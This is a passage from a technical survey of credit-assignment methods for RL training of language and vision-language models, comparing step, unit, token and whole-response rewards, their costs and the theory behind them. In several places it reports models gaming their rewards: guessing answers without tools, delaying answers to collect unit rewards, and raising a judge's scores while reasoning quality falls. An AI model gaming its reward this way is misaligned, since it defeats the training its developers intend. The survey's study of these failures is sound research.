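Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, train a process reward model instead. They first fine-tune the policy on 300,000 solutions written by GPT-4o, with special markers that make it easy to find where each step begins and ends. Each step has a short name, a thought and a reflection that relates the thought to the image and to earlier steps.

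The judge has 38 billion parameters and was trained on 200,000 examples. Half were labelled using 16 sampled continuations per step, and half by GPT-4o, which rated each step good, neutral or bad. Neutral steps counted as correct only if the final answer was right, so the labels partly reflect the outcome. On unseen questions, the judge agreed with 87.3 per cent of the step labels, some of which are themselves wrong.

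The policy was LLaVA-NeXT, with 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained it with GRPO, using five responses per question and 100 training steps. They also trained it separately with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | MathVista | MMStar | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 51.4 | 54.7 | 67.4 | 57.8 |
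| GRPO with answer checks | 54.3 | 57.9 | 71.4 | 61.2 |
| GRPO with the judge | 56.3 | 59.1 | 73.7 | 63.0 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by answer checks | 53.5 | 58.1 | 70.0 | 60.5 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by the judge's answer scores | 53.1 | 57.3 | 69.7 | 60.0 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by the judge's step and answer scores | 54.7 | 58.9 | 71.7 | 61.8 |

With GRPO, the judge beat answer checks on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 points on average. The judge is much larger than the policy and was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so the gain may come from that extra information rather than from scoring smaller units.

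The DPO rows separate the two explanations a little better. The judge's assessment of the answer alone worked slightly less well than an exact check. Adding its step scores raised the average by nearly two points, so those scores contain useful information. But DPO compares whole responses, and the step scores only helped decide which response in a pair was better, so the experiment doesn't show that individual steps need separate credit.

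The final answer was also still a better guide than the steps to which response to prefer. When Chen and colleagues used the judge to pick one response from 16, accuracy on M3CoT first rose and then fell as they moved weight from the answer score to the average step score. They chose to give the step score 20 per cent of the weight. Reasoning grew longer with each round of DPO when they chose the pairs by checking answers, but at first grew shorter when they used the judge instead.

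### Testing the description without the image

A step judge must still look at the image to notice a misreading. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VISION-SR1*, avoid the need for a judge by having the policy test its own description of the image:

1. The policy sees the image and the question. It writes a description, then its reasoning, then an answer.
2. The same policy sees only the question and the description, and answers again.
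3. The first answer earns the answer reward if it is right, and the description earns a visual reward if the second answer is right. Both rewards include a small bonus for correct formatting.
4. The algorithm normalises the two rewards separately and adds their losses with equal weight.

In the chart problem, suppose the second pass always calculates correctly. The descriptions in A, C and D pass and the one in B fails, so the visual advantages for A to D are +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 and +0.58. The test distinguishes the misreading in B from the bad division in C, which an answer check could not do. It still passes D, because it checks only whether a description leads to the right answer, not whether it is true. A description that just states the answer would also pass.

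The paper is inconsistent about which tokens receive the visual advantage. Its stated aim is to credit the description, but its loss formula applies this advantage to the tokens of the second pass, which reads the description rather than writing it. Taken literally, the formula would train the policy to reason better from descriptions, and the description itself would get credit only from the answer reward.

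Li and colleagues compared the method with answer-only training on the same 47,000 examples. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and visual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The gains of 1.5 to 3.5 points took fairly little extra training time, because the second pass needs no additional model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 20 training steps took about 13 hours instead of 10.5.

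It is less clear that the policy came to rely more on the image. Li and colleagues measured how often a model answered correctly even though another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not reach that answer from its description. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this "language shortcut rate" averaged 8.4 per cent over the seven benchmarks with the visual reward and 9.1 per cent without it. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it averaged 8.7 per cent either way. (The averages printed in the paper, 9.8 and 10.1, don't match its seven individual results.) The visual reward raised the same model's score by 1.3 points on ViLP, a benchmark built to expose answers based on prior knowledge instead of the image.

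*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) assigns credit for perception and reasoning to different parts of the network. Its method, MSPO, has the model answer a checklist about the image separately from the main question. The resulting perception reward updates only the vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors. The final-answer reward updates the language model and the projector that connects it to the encoder. In the chart problem, the penalty for misreading a bar would then go to the encoder, while the penalty for a division error would go to the language model and projector. This split is imperfect because the model can also misread a chart when the language model uses the wrong part of a good encoder representation.

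### Scoring perception steps on their own scale

*PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) starts from the confidence signal that text-only methods use, which is how much each step changes the probability of the correct answer. If $c_k$ is the log-probability of the correct answer after step $k$, the gain from that step is $g_k=c_k-c_{k-1}$. PACR, a text-only method, gives each step a discounted sum of its own gain and all later gains. It rescales these sums so that the lowest in the group is 0 and the highest is 1, then adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

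Yoon and colleagues argue that this common scale distorts the credit given for reading the image. In their labelled sample, 31.4 per cent of steps described the image and the rest reasoned from text, so the text steps largely determine the lowest and highest values. Suppose three perception steps have sums of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, while the text steps range from −1 to 3. On the common scale, the perception steps get 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, so the best reading gets only 0.10 more than the worst. Scaled separately from the text steps, they get 0, 0.5 and 1.

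To separate the two kinds of step, PDCR measures how much more probable the step's text $h_k$ is with the real image $I$ than with a blank white one:

$$V_k=\log\pi_\theta(h_k\mid I,q,h_{<k})-\log\pi_\theta(h_k\mid I_{\text{white}},q,h_{<k})$$

Here $q$ is the question. "April is 50" should be much less probable without the chart, while "10/40 is 25 per cent" should be about as probable with or without it, because the figures are already in the text. The method then splits the steps into two groups at the threshold that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible.

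This split agreed with the labels for 76.2 per cent of steps, compared with at most 67.5 per cent when always taking a fixed share of the highest scores. The split is still rough, because calling every step textual would have been right for 68.6 per cent of steps.

The next table gives average accuracy on the seven benchmarks that Li and colleagues also used for Vision-SR1.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
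|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.6 | 51.5 |
| GRPO with dynamic sampling | 44.1 | 52.0 |
| Confidence rewards on one scale (PACR) | 44.4 | 52.2 |
| Confidence rewards, steps split at random | 44.1 | 52.3 |
| Confidence rewards, split by dependence on the image (PDCR) | 45.2 | 52.9 |

The last three rows use the same reward source and the same steps, so comparing them tests the effect of separate scales fairly directly. Splitting the steps by dependence on the image added 0.7 or 0.8 points to PACR, while splitting them at random added almost nothing. The improvement is small but consistent with Yoon and colleagues' explanation. PACR used about 1.5 times as much compute per training step as GRPO, and PDCR used slightly more than PACR, but both produced shorter responses.

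Baseline scores differ between papers by more than these gains. Li and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same data with answer rewards, but on the same benchmarks the first group reported an average of 47.1 and the second reported 43.6. Comparing Vision-SR1 with PDCR across the two papers would therefore mean little.

PDCR also leaves some credit-assignment errors uncorrected. The rescaled step score always lies between 0 and 1, so on its own it never penalizes a step, even one that makes the right answer less likely. Because the score includes later gains, the correct readings in response C lose credit when the division goes wrong. As with other forms of separate normalization, the separate scale can magnify meaningless differences, here between equally good readings.

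### Credit for individual tokens

To find the tokens that depend on the image, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought*, compare the model's internal representation of each response token with its representations of the parts of the image, and average the similarity over all layers. On geometry problems, similarity was clearly higher in correct responses than in incorrect ones among the most image-related tokens, but the difference was negligible among the least image-related. Removing the image also changed the representations of the image-related tokens most. These tokens were typically words for shapes and positions, while the tokens the model was most uncertain about tended to mark a check or a change of direction in the reasoning.

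Their method, PEPO, combines the two signals. If $v_t$ is the similarity and $H_t$ the entropy of token $t$, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the response of $T$ tokens, the weight and the resulting advantage are

$$w_t=T\cdot\mathrm{softmax}_t\big[(1+\alpha\tanh g_t)\,v_t\big],\qquad A_t=\big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda w_t\big]A,$$

where $g_t$ is $v_t+H_t$ minus its average over the response, and $A$ is the GRPO advantage. The softmax makes the weights positive with an average of 1. The factor $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so all tokens start with equal credit. Entropy changes a token's weight only in proportion to its similarity, which prevents the method from favouring uncertain words unrelated to the image.

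PEPO's reported gains over GRPO on geometry, mathematics and logic averaged 3.67 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 3.51 for InternVL3-2B. Its gains over DAPO were uneven, at 0.45 and 5.15 points. In a task that required locating an object in an image, PEPO improved on GRPO by 0.86 points, while weighting by entropy alone led to collapse.

Like the text-only token weights, these positive weights can't correct an advantage with the wrong sign. In response B, PEPO would probably put more of the penalty on the misread bar, which is right. In response C, it would put more of the penalty on the two correct readings, and in response D, it would put more of the reward on the two false readings. Li and colleagues' method identifies where the model looked but doesn't check whether it read correctly.

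Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, instead take an existing judge and estimate how much each token contributed to its score. The method, P2T, uses the padding-token test described earlier, but measures the fall in the judge's score $R$ instead of the change in the policy's predicted answer. It approximates the influence $I_i$ of every token with a single forward and backward pass:

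$$I_i\approx\nabla_{e_i}R^{\top}(e_i-e_\varnothing)$$

The vector $e_i$ represents token $i$ in the judge's input and $e_\varnothing$ represents the padding token. No new reward model needs training. The influences then determine each token's reward, which the algorithm multiplies by a constant and adds to the GRPO advantage:

$$r_i=R+\omega R\,\frac{e^{I_i}}{\sum_j e^{I_j}}$$

Wu and colleagues report that this beat the answer reward on MathVista by 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5.6 points for LLaVA-CoT-11B. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the attribution, because the first term gives the judge's full score to every token. The attributed part may be small. Its shares add up to 1, so in a 400-token response with $R=0.8$, the first term gives each token 0.8 and the second gives an average of $0.002\,\omega$. The total over $N$ tokens is $(N+\omega)R$, although the paper gives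 it as $R$. A fair test would add the judge's score to every token without the attribution and measure how much of the 4.9-point gain remained.

The formula also gives a smaller but still positive reward to tokens that lowered the judge's score. Wu and colleagues keep the common term to limit the harm from errors in the estimated influences.

### One reward for each proposition

*ViRC* uses units larger than a step. Each "critical reasoning unit" contains one view of the image and one or more lines of text that together establish a single intermediate proposition. For the chart problem, one unit might crop the image to the March bar and conclude that its value is 40, a second might do the same for April, and a third might calculate the increase. The model gets a view by calling one of three tools, which crop an image, rescale it or display an earlier image again.

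The researchers built a dataset of 100,000 worked examples. A language model split each solution into small steps and named the object each step was about. Consecutive steps about the same object became one unit, and the examples average 4.27 units each. Some examples include wrong attempts up to their first error, followed by a correct solution, so that the model being trained learns to recover.

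Training has three stages. The model first learns the unit structure from text alone, then trains on the same examples again with the images that the tools return, and finally goes through reinforcement learning. The vision encoder stays fixed throughout, so the model can correct a misreading by looking more closely or by interpreting the same representation better, but it can't improve how the encoder represents an image.

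The reinforcement learning stage differs from ordinary GRPO because the policy doesn't write whole responses. It starts from a partial solution with some units already complete and samples a group of continuations, each of which is either one more unit or a final answer. The rewards are:

| Continuation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 |
| Unit: coherence of the text | Up to 0.5 |
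| Unit: relevance of the view | Up to 0.4 |
| Unit: expected type of tool | 0.1 |
| Invalid format, including redundant tool calls | −1 |

(The paper's supplement swaps the first two weights for units, giving 0.4 to the text and 0.5 to the view.) GRPO normalises these rewards within the group and applies each continuation's advantage to all its tokens except those a tool returned.

All the continuations in a group share the same history, so the group average is a baseline for that exact point in the solution, whereas in ordinary GRPO it is a baseline only for the start. The text-only tree methods get a similar benefit from shared openings, but they follow each branch to a final answer and calculate its value from the results. ViRC stops after one unit and uses Qwen2.5-VL, a 72-billion-parameter model, to score it, without checking whether the unit led to a right answer.

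The judge's scores combine correctness and apparent usefulness. To score coherence, the judge sees the question, the correct final answer and the earlier reasoning. It is told to consider first whether the new text is correct and then whether it advances the solution. It doesn't see the image for this score, so a misread value may look coherent. With a second prompt, the judge sees the image and the chosen view. Sound reasoning then earns full marks with a precise crop and 0.8 with the whole image or a poor crop.

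The scores aren't based on the outcome, so they can penalize invalid reasoning that leads to the right answer. But a unit can also score well without making success more likely.

### When a unit pays as much as an answer

ViRC caps the sum of its unit rewards at 1, the same as the reward for a right answer, to prevent reward hacking, according to its supplement. The cap stops a single unit from earning more than a right answer, but units can still earn more than answers do on average, and the average determines which kind of continuation becomes more likely.

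If the policy has a probability $p$ of being right when it answers now, its average reward for answering is $p$, so training favours writing another unit whenever that unit's score is higher than $p$. Suppose a group contains one right answer (reward 1), one wrong answer (reward 0) and two units that each score 0.9. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the normalised advantage is +0.49 for each unit, +0.74 for the right answer and −1.72 for the wrong answer. The two answers average −0.49, so the policy learns to delay answering.

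Delaying the answer can be sensible, since a model that has read only one of the chart's two bars should look at the other first. Ideally, the reward for a unit would be the model's chance of eventually succeeding after it. A careful judge's scores might come close to that on easy problems, but on hard ones the judge can give 0.9 to a well-written unit that leaves the model with little chance of success.

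The reward can favour even a redundant unit over answering. The judge's instructions give 0.5 to 0.7 for text that is correct but adds little. With a coherence score of 0.6, a view score of 0.8 for a poor new crop and no tool bonus, the unit receives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. If the policy would answer correctly 85 per cent of the time, answering has the higher expected reward. If it would answer correctly only 40 per cent of the time, the redundant unit does, although it does nothing to improve that chance. The same comparison applies after each further unit. Every training sample ends after one continuation, so training never penalises the policy for failing to finish. The penalty for redundant tool calls helps somewhat, but a slightly different crop might avoid it.

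ViRC's experiments with parts of the method removed produced two kinds of failure, which the reward values help to explain. Without the judge's scores, the model stopped using tools and guessed the answer. The paper describes this as classic reward hacking, caused by the lack of any incentive to keep the text consistent with the image. Without the scores, a unit could receive a reward of at most 0.1, so answering at once had a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right was above 10 per cent.

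When the researchers replaced their selected training fragments with random ones, the model failed in the opposite way. It called tools far more often and rarely gave a final answer. Half of the 8,000 selected fragments come from the longest solutions and stop just before the last unit. The other half stop before a late unit that examines a small part of the image. Random fragments often stop much earlier, when an immediate answer would usually be wrong and another unit nearly always earns a higher reward.

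Removing the 0.1 reward for the expected tool also led to too many tool calls and too few answers. The payoffs don't explain this case, since removing the reward slightly lowered a unit's maximum reward. The paper suggests that without this reward the model no longer learned which tool suited which kind of reasoning, and explored without direction.

### What reinforcement learning added

ViRC's 7-billion-parameter model gained 18.8 points on average on three mathematics benchmarks, but most of the gain came before reinforcement learning. The mathematics column in the next table is the average of these three benchmarks. The table also includes VisualProbe, a benchmark of questions about fine details in high-resolution images.

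| Training | Mathematics | VisualProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.0 | 29.7 |
| Fine-tuning on text | 72.5 | 33.0 |
| Then fine-tuning with images | 74.6 | 32.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 77.8 | 43.6 |
| *Reinforcement learning with one part changed:* | | |
| No judge scores for units | 75.7 | 37.9 |
| No reward for the expected tool | 76.1 | 38.4 |
| Random fragments | 70.4 | 35.4 |

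Fine-tuning accounts for 15.6 of the 18.8 points and reinforcement learning for 3.2. The judge's scores contributed about 2 of those 3.2 points, going by the run without them. On VisualProbe, reinforcement learning added 10.8 points, and about half of that gain disappeared without the judge's scores. Rewarding a good view plausibly helps more when the answer depends on a small detail than when the image is a simple diagram.

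The model that had learned to skip the tools and guess still scored slightly higher on mathematics benchmarks than it had before reinforcement learning. Accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of hacking.

The choice of starting points mattered more for mathematics than either unit reward. With the same rewards but random fragments as starting points, the model scored 4.2 points lower than it had before reinforcement learning. A method that trains on single continuations needs the right mix of places where the model should continue and places where it should stop.

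### Whether unit scores are less noisy

*ViRC* claims that rewarding whole units avoids the noise of step-level rewards, but this depends on how the update would use the step scores. Suppose each score from the judge has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a unit contains four steps. Scoring the unit once gives an error of 0.2. Scoring the steps separately gives an error of 0.4 if the scores are added, 0.1 if they are averaged, and 0.2 per step if each step keeps its own score. In this example, the unit score is less noisy only when the alternative is adding the step scores.

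A larger unit could still be easier to judge. The judge may be unable to assess "The bar reaches the fifth line" until the next step explains what the fifth line stands for, whereas a complete proposition is either established or not. This is a reasonable argument for ViRC's units, but the paper doesn't report how much the judge's scores vary when it rescores the same unit, or how often those scores agree with human judgements of units and of steps.

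Two other features of the method probably do reduce noise. The continuations in a group share the same history, and each sample ends with the unit being scored, so later mistakes can't affect that unit's reward. Neither feature depends on the size of the unit, since the policy could sample one step at a time from a shared history and have the same judge score it.

The paper's test of the units doesn't show whether rewarding them works better than rewarding steps or whole responses. The version "without" units scored 75.6 on the mathematics benchmarks, 2.2 points below the full method. That version skipped the first of three fine-tuning stages, the one that teaches the unit structure, so the gap measures the benefit of that extra training. No experiment in the paper keeps the fine-tuning, the judge and the starting fragments the same and changes only whether a reward covers a step, a unit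 or a whole response.

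## When finer credit pays: cost, theory and matched comparisons

Finer credit usually takes extra computation, so it is worthwhile only if it beats answer-only training given the same computation. This is a harder test than beating it after the same number of updates.

### The cost at 10,000 tokens

Suppose the policy writes eight responses of 10,000 tokens to a problem, with 100 tokens in each step and 2,000 in each chunk. Answer-only GRPO generates 80,000 tokens. Sampling-based credit assignment also generates continuations from the boundaries between steps or chunks. On average, a continuation is half as long as the full response. If a response has $L$ tokens in $n$ equal parts, and $K$ continuations start at each boundary, it needs $K(n-1)L/2$ extra tokens.

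| Source of credit | Extra tokens for the group | Total generation (GRPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | None | 1 |
| Judge that scores all steps in one pass | 80,000 read | 1 |
| Judge that writes as much as it reads | 80,000 read, 80,000 written | 2 |
| One continuation per chunk boundary | 160,000 written | 3 |
| Nine continuations per chunk boundary | 1.44 million written | 19 |
| Nine continuations per step boundary | 35.6 million written | 446.5 |

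Reading is much faster than writing because a model processes a finished text in parallel but generates one token at a time. A judge's pass therefore takes fairly little time unless the judge is much larger than the policy. The number of continuation tokens grows with the square of the response length if steps have a fixed length, but only linearly if the number of chunks is fixed.

With the 19-fold increase in computation shown in the table, answer-only training could use 19 groups of eight responses or one group of 152. If the policy solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight has an 8 per cent chance of containing both right and wrong answers, compared with 78 per cent for a group of 152. Nineteen groups of eight, each on a different problem of that difficulty, would include on average 1.5 useful groups, meaning those with both right and wrong answers.

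By a rough calculation, sampling continuations to estimate step values is unlikely to reduce gradient noise as much as using the same tokens to generate more responses. With exact values, the variances of the step advantages add up to the variance of the final reward. Under an answer-only reward, each of the $n$ steps has that whole variance. If all steps matter equally to the gradient, exact credit therefore reduces the noise variance at most $n$-fold, which is 100-fold for the steps here and fivefold for the chunks. Using the same tokens for more responses would reduce it 446.5-fold and 19-fold. Only the version with one continuation per chunk boundary could do better, because it triples generation for a possible fivefold reduction, and its sampling errors may cancel that gain. However, this calculation counts only generated tokens and leaves out the computation needed to train the policy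 on the extra responses, which continuations don't require.

### A test at equal computation

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured both overheads in 1,668 training runs on six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the sampled rewards, they cut each response at five fixed positions and credited each of the six pieces with the change it made to the response's estimated chance of success. With four continuations sampled at each cut, these made up 91 per cent of all generated tokens, as the formula above predicts. The same token budget allowed 584 updates with answer-only GRPO but only 50 with this reward.

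The next table shows how Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH differed from answer-only GRPO's, in percentage points.

| Use of the extra computation | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, crediting changes in predicted value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, used only as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |
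| Choosing problems of medium difficulty | +0.8 | +0.5 |

After the same number of updates, training with the four-continuation reward scored 1.5 points higher than answer-only GRPO. The finer credit improved each update, but by far too little to make up for running fewer of them. The deficits are smaller at equal training time because the software generates continuations in large batches and the policy never trains on them.

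These sampled rewards were at a disadvantage because Singh and colleagues added them to the usual GRPO advantage, so its noise remained. Setlur and colleagues pointed out that adding a step's own advantage to an outcome reward mainly makes the update larger. A version modelled on VinePPO used only the value changes. In a separate test with responses of up to 768 tokens, it finished 1.1 points behind answer-only GRPO at equal training time. The version with one continuation per cut also finished 1.1 points behind, but with a 95 per cent interval from 2.8 points behind to 0.5 ahead.

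Singh and colleagues' result doesn't contradict VinePPO's original saving in training time, because that saving was relative to PPO and they did not reproduce VinePPO's recipe. Their result does show that a gain per update can become a large loss once the work of generating continuations is included.

The computation could instead go towards choosing training problems, as in the last row of the table. Before each update, a small predictor estimated the policy's chance of success on each of 24 candidate problems. Training used the six with estimates closest to 50 per cent and two others chosen at random. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but brought no significant gain for the other four models on the same mix of problems. DAPO's dynamic sampling lowered accuracy by 1.8 points in this setting because the token count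 included the groups it generated and then discarded.

Even the gain from choosing problems was no larger than better tuning could achieve. With twice the initial learning rate, answer-only GRPO came within half a point of the version with problem selection. Many reported gains from finer credit are also only a point or two, so under-tuned baselines could account for some of them.

### Why DeepSeek rejected step judges

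The models in that test were small and their responses short. For much larger models, the main evidence is what developers report about their own training. DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decisions behind several research projects, lists the reasons DeepSeek gave:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
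- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A trained judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it complicates the training process.

*DeepSeek-R1* also describes reward hacking with a helpfulness reward model: the policy learned to raise its scores while its performance on complex reasoning tasks fell. Extra computation is also expensive at this scale. Training R1-Zero took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours, so a credit method that doubled the training time would have added another 101,000 or so.

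These objections apply to trained judges. Sampling needs no judge of intermediate steps and can divide a response at any point, so its main obstacle is computation. DeepSeek's experience also dates from early 2025, before most of the remedies for reward hacking described earlier.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a more recent report on a family of open-weight models, still uses GRPO as its baseline. It releases training tasks with verifiers and reports GRPO results on them for a 9-billion-parameter model distilled from MiMo. These baselines are a recommended starting point for other researchers, but only weak evidence of how leading developers train their largest models.

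### Whether outcomes are enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that learning from outcomes is not fundamentally much harder than learning from step rewards. They consider a fixed dataset of responses from a single policy. Each step has a true reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. Their method fits a step-reward function so that its totals match the observed outcomes as closely as possible. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards, and passes the data to any algorithm that needs step rewards.

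For a new policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated average reward is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|D|}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. $C$ measures how well the data cover the new policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ reaches a state and takes an action there to how often $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ does. The result assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the data cover everything the new policy might do.

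Surprisingly, it is enough for the data to cover individual states and actions rather than whole responses, even though errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel out in responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ and add up in those from a new policy. If the new policy is twice as likely to make each of 20 choices, it is about a million times as likely to generate the whole sequence, but $C$ can stay near 2 if different routes lead to the same states.

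The proof uses those shared states to show that errors can't cancel out undetected. Once the state is known, what came before it is independent of what comes after. So if the errors before or after a frequently visited state varied much, the total error would vary too, and the fitted function would not match the outcomes.

Response length still matters, because the amount of data must grow with $H^3$ to keep the bound constant. Twice as many steps therefore need eight times as much data. Jia and colleagues call the two kinds of supervision statistically similar because this growth is polynomial rather than exponential, but a polynomial factor can be very large in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a gap of about $n/\log n$ in the number of examples needed to learn to verify chains of $n$ steps, and notes that this gap is compatible with the earlier theorem. By that estimate,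 step labels reduce the number of examples 6.7-fold for 20 steps and 21.7-fold for 100.

The theorem is also less informative for text than for many other tasks. In text generation, different partial solutions never share a state, so covering the final state means covering the whole response, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in discussing token-level training of language models. $C$ can then grow exponentially with response length. Guarantees for process supervision also depend on $C$, so the two kinds of supervision remain comparable, but neither guarantee is much use when $C$ is that large.

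Practice can differ from the theory for other reasons. GRPO doesn't fit a step-reward function to past outcomes, and Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap comes from limitations of the algorithms. The theorem also assumes that step rewards add up to the outcome, but human labels of correctness don't have to. The halving guess in the divisor problem is invalid, but no one could learn that from outcome data alone, however much they had.

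The result also does not extend to every problem in which the policy collects its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when a suitable coverage condition holds. It also constructs a problem in which learning from outcomes takes a number of samples exponential in $d$, the number of reward parameters, while learning from step rewards takes only about $d^2$. This problem has only two steps, so long responses are not the only source of difficulty.

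When a developer uses step rewards, theory supports rewarding changes in value. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any fixed policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, because on average they add up to the new policy's expected reward minus a constant, the fixed policy's expected reward. Rewarding the chance of success after each step has no such guarantee and can favour a worse policy. This fits the failure Setlur and colleagues saw when they rewarded a strong prover's chance of success directly.

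### Why text logs may not reveal credit

Another theoretical question is whether a step's contribution can be estimated from the available data at all. Zhang defines that contribution as the difference in average reward between the action the model took and a specified alternative, starting from the same state. If an experimenter restores that state, tries both actions and continues in the same way after each, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the contribution.

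Logs alone can leave even its sign unknown. Suppose an agent calls tool A when a hidden condition holds and tool B when it doesn't, and the condition holds half the time. The text before the call is always the same, and every logged call succeeds. There are at least two possible explanations:

- A always works, and B works only when the condition is absent. Using A every time would then succeed 50 percentage points more often than using B every time.
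- B always works, and A works only when the condition holds. Using B every time would then have the same advantage.

Both produce identical logs, so it is impossible to determine from the logs which tool deserves more credit. Trying both tools from the same restored state would show which one does.

For plain text reasoning, feeding the partial response back to the model comes close to restoring the state. An agent's environment is harder to restore because it may include files, websites or other hidden conditions. Even with the state restored, this method measures only contribution to the reward, so it would still credit the halving guess.

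### How often papers make fair comparisons

Zhang also checked what 42 papers on credit assignment report about their experiments.

| Feature of the experiments | Papers (of 42) |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that credits whole responses | 40 |
| Experiment that isolates the credit rule | 39 |
| Model, data and budget all matched | 19 |
| Extra cost of the credit method given as a number | 21 |
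| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Most of the 42 papers test whether their credit rule contributes to their own system, but fewer than half fully match the budget across the methods they compare. Repeated training runs are especially rare in work on reasoning, where only one of 15 papers has them. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell a gain of one or two points from normal variation between runs. The papers are not a random sample, and missing information doesn't show that a method fails.

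As of July 2026, Zhang knew of no systematic answer to whether a fixed budget is better spent on more rollouts or finer credit. Experiments by Singh and colleagues in November answer part of this question for short mathematics responses.

### Whole responses, steps and chunks side by side

No comparison yet appears to keep the reward source and the computation fixed while changing only whether credit goes to whole responses, steps or chunks. Guo and colleagues varied chunk size on short mathematics problems, and in the comparison for vision-language models, the step-level version had a much larger judge.

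*Reward Granularity in RLVR* shows how easily the source of a reward is confused with the unit of credit. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. Rewarding steps that matched a reference solution gave 63.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.8 per cent for rewarding the answer. They averaged the step scores into a single reward for the response, so every token still got the same credit, and the gain came from the extra information in the reference solutions. On a set of 45 problems, 22 per cent of responses had sound reasoning with the step reward, compared with 40 per cent with the answer reward.

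The closest thing to a three-way comparison comes from agents. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested several methods on household tasks in a text simulator (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and question answering with a search tool (SearchQA). Their own method, PROVER, looks for one decisive chunk in a successful attempt:

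1. It selects groups of eight attempts in which some succeeded but fewer than half did.
2. A language-model judge compares a successful attempt with the failures and picks out up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference.
3. The program restores the environment just before and just after those turns, and the policy writes eight continuations from each point.
4. If the success rate is higher after the chunk, the algorithm adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of the chunk's tokens.

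The judge decides only where to look, and actual outcomes determine the size of the credit. The table shows average scores on the three tasks.

| Method | Unit of credit | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole attempt | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many rollouts as PROVER | Whole attempt | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO, comparing actions from repeated states | Step | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| CriticSearch, using a judge's labels | Step | 54.3 | 62.3 |
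| SPO-chain | Chunk | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| SPO-tree | Chunk | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| PROVER | One selected chunk | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Chunk-level methods have both the best and the worst results for the smaller model, so the size of the unit doesn't predict the score. Finding the right place to assign credit seems to matter more. When Jung and colleagues replaced the judge's choice with a random chunk and kept everything else the same, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 64.4 to 59.7, slightly below plain GRPO.

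PROVER also generated only 2.4 to 16.8 per cent more tokens than GRPO for the larger model, partly because many groups did not qualify. Even with the same number of rollouts, however, an update took 10 per cent longer than GRPO's on ALFWorld and 62 per cent longer on SearchQA. The judge was a separate commercial model. The reported uncertainty comes from repeated evaluations, which don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. PROVER ignores negative estimates, so sampling errors can add credit to a useless chunk but never penalize it.

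### Where finer credit needs little extra computation

Two other experiments support finer credit that doesn't rely on continuations. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter agent on tasks that take tens of steps. A judge checks each finished attempt against a list of criteria and names the steps responsible for each verdict. If $A$ is the attempt's GRPO advantage, $N$ its number of tokens and $n_j$ the number in step $j$, each token in that step gets

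$$a_j=A\,\frac{N w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}.$$

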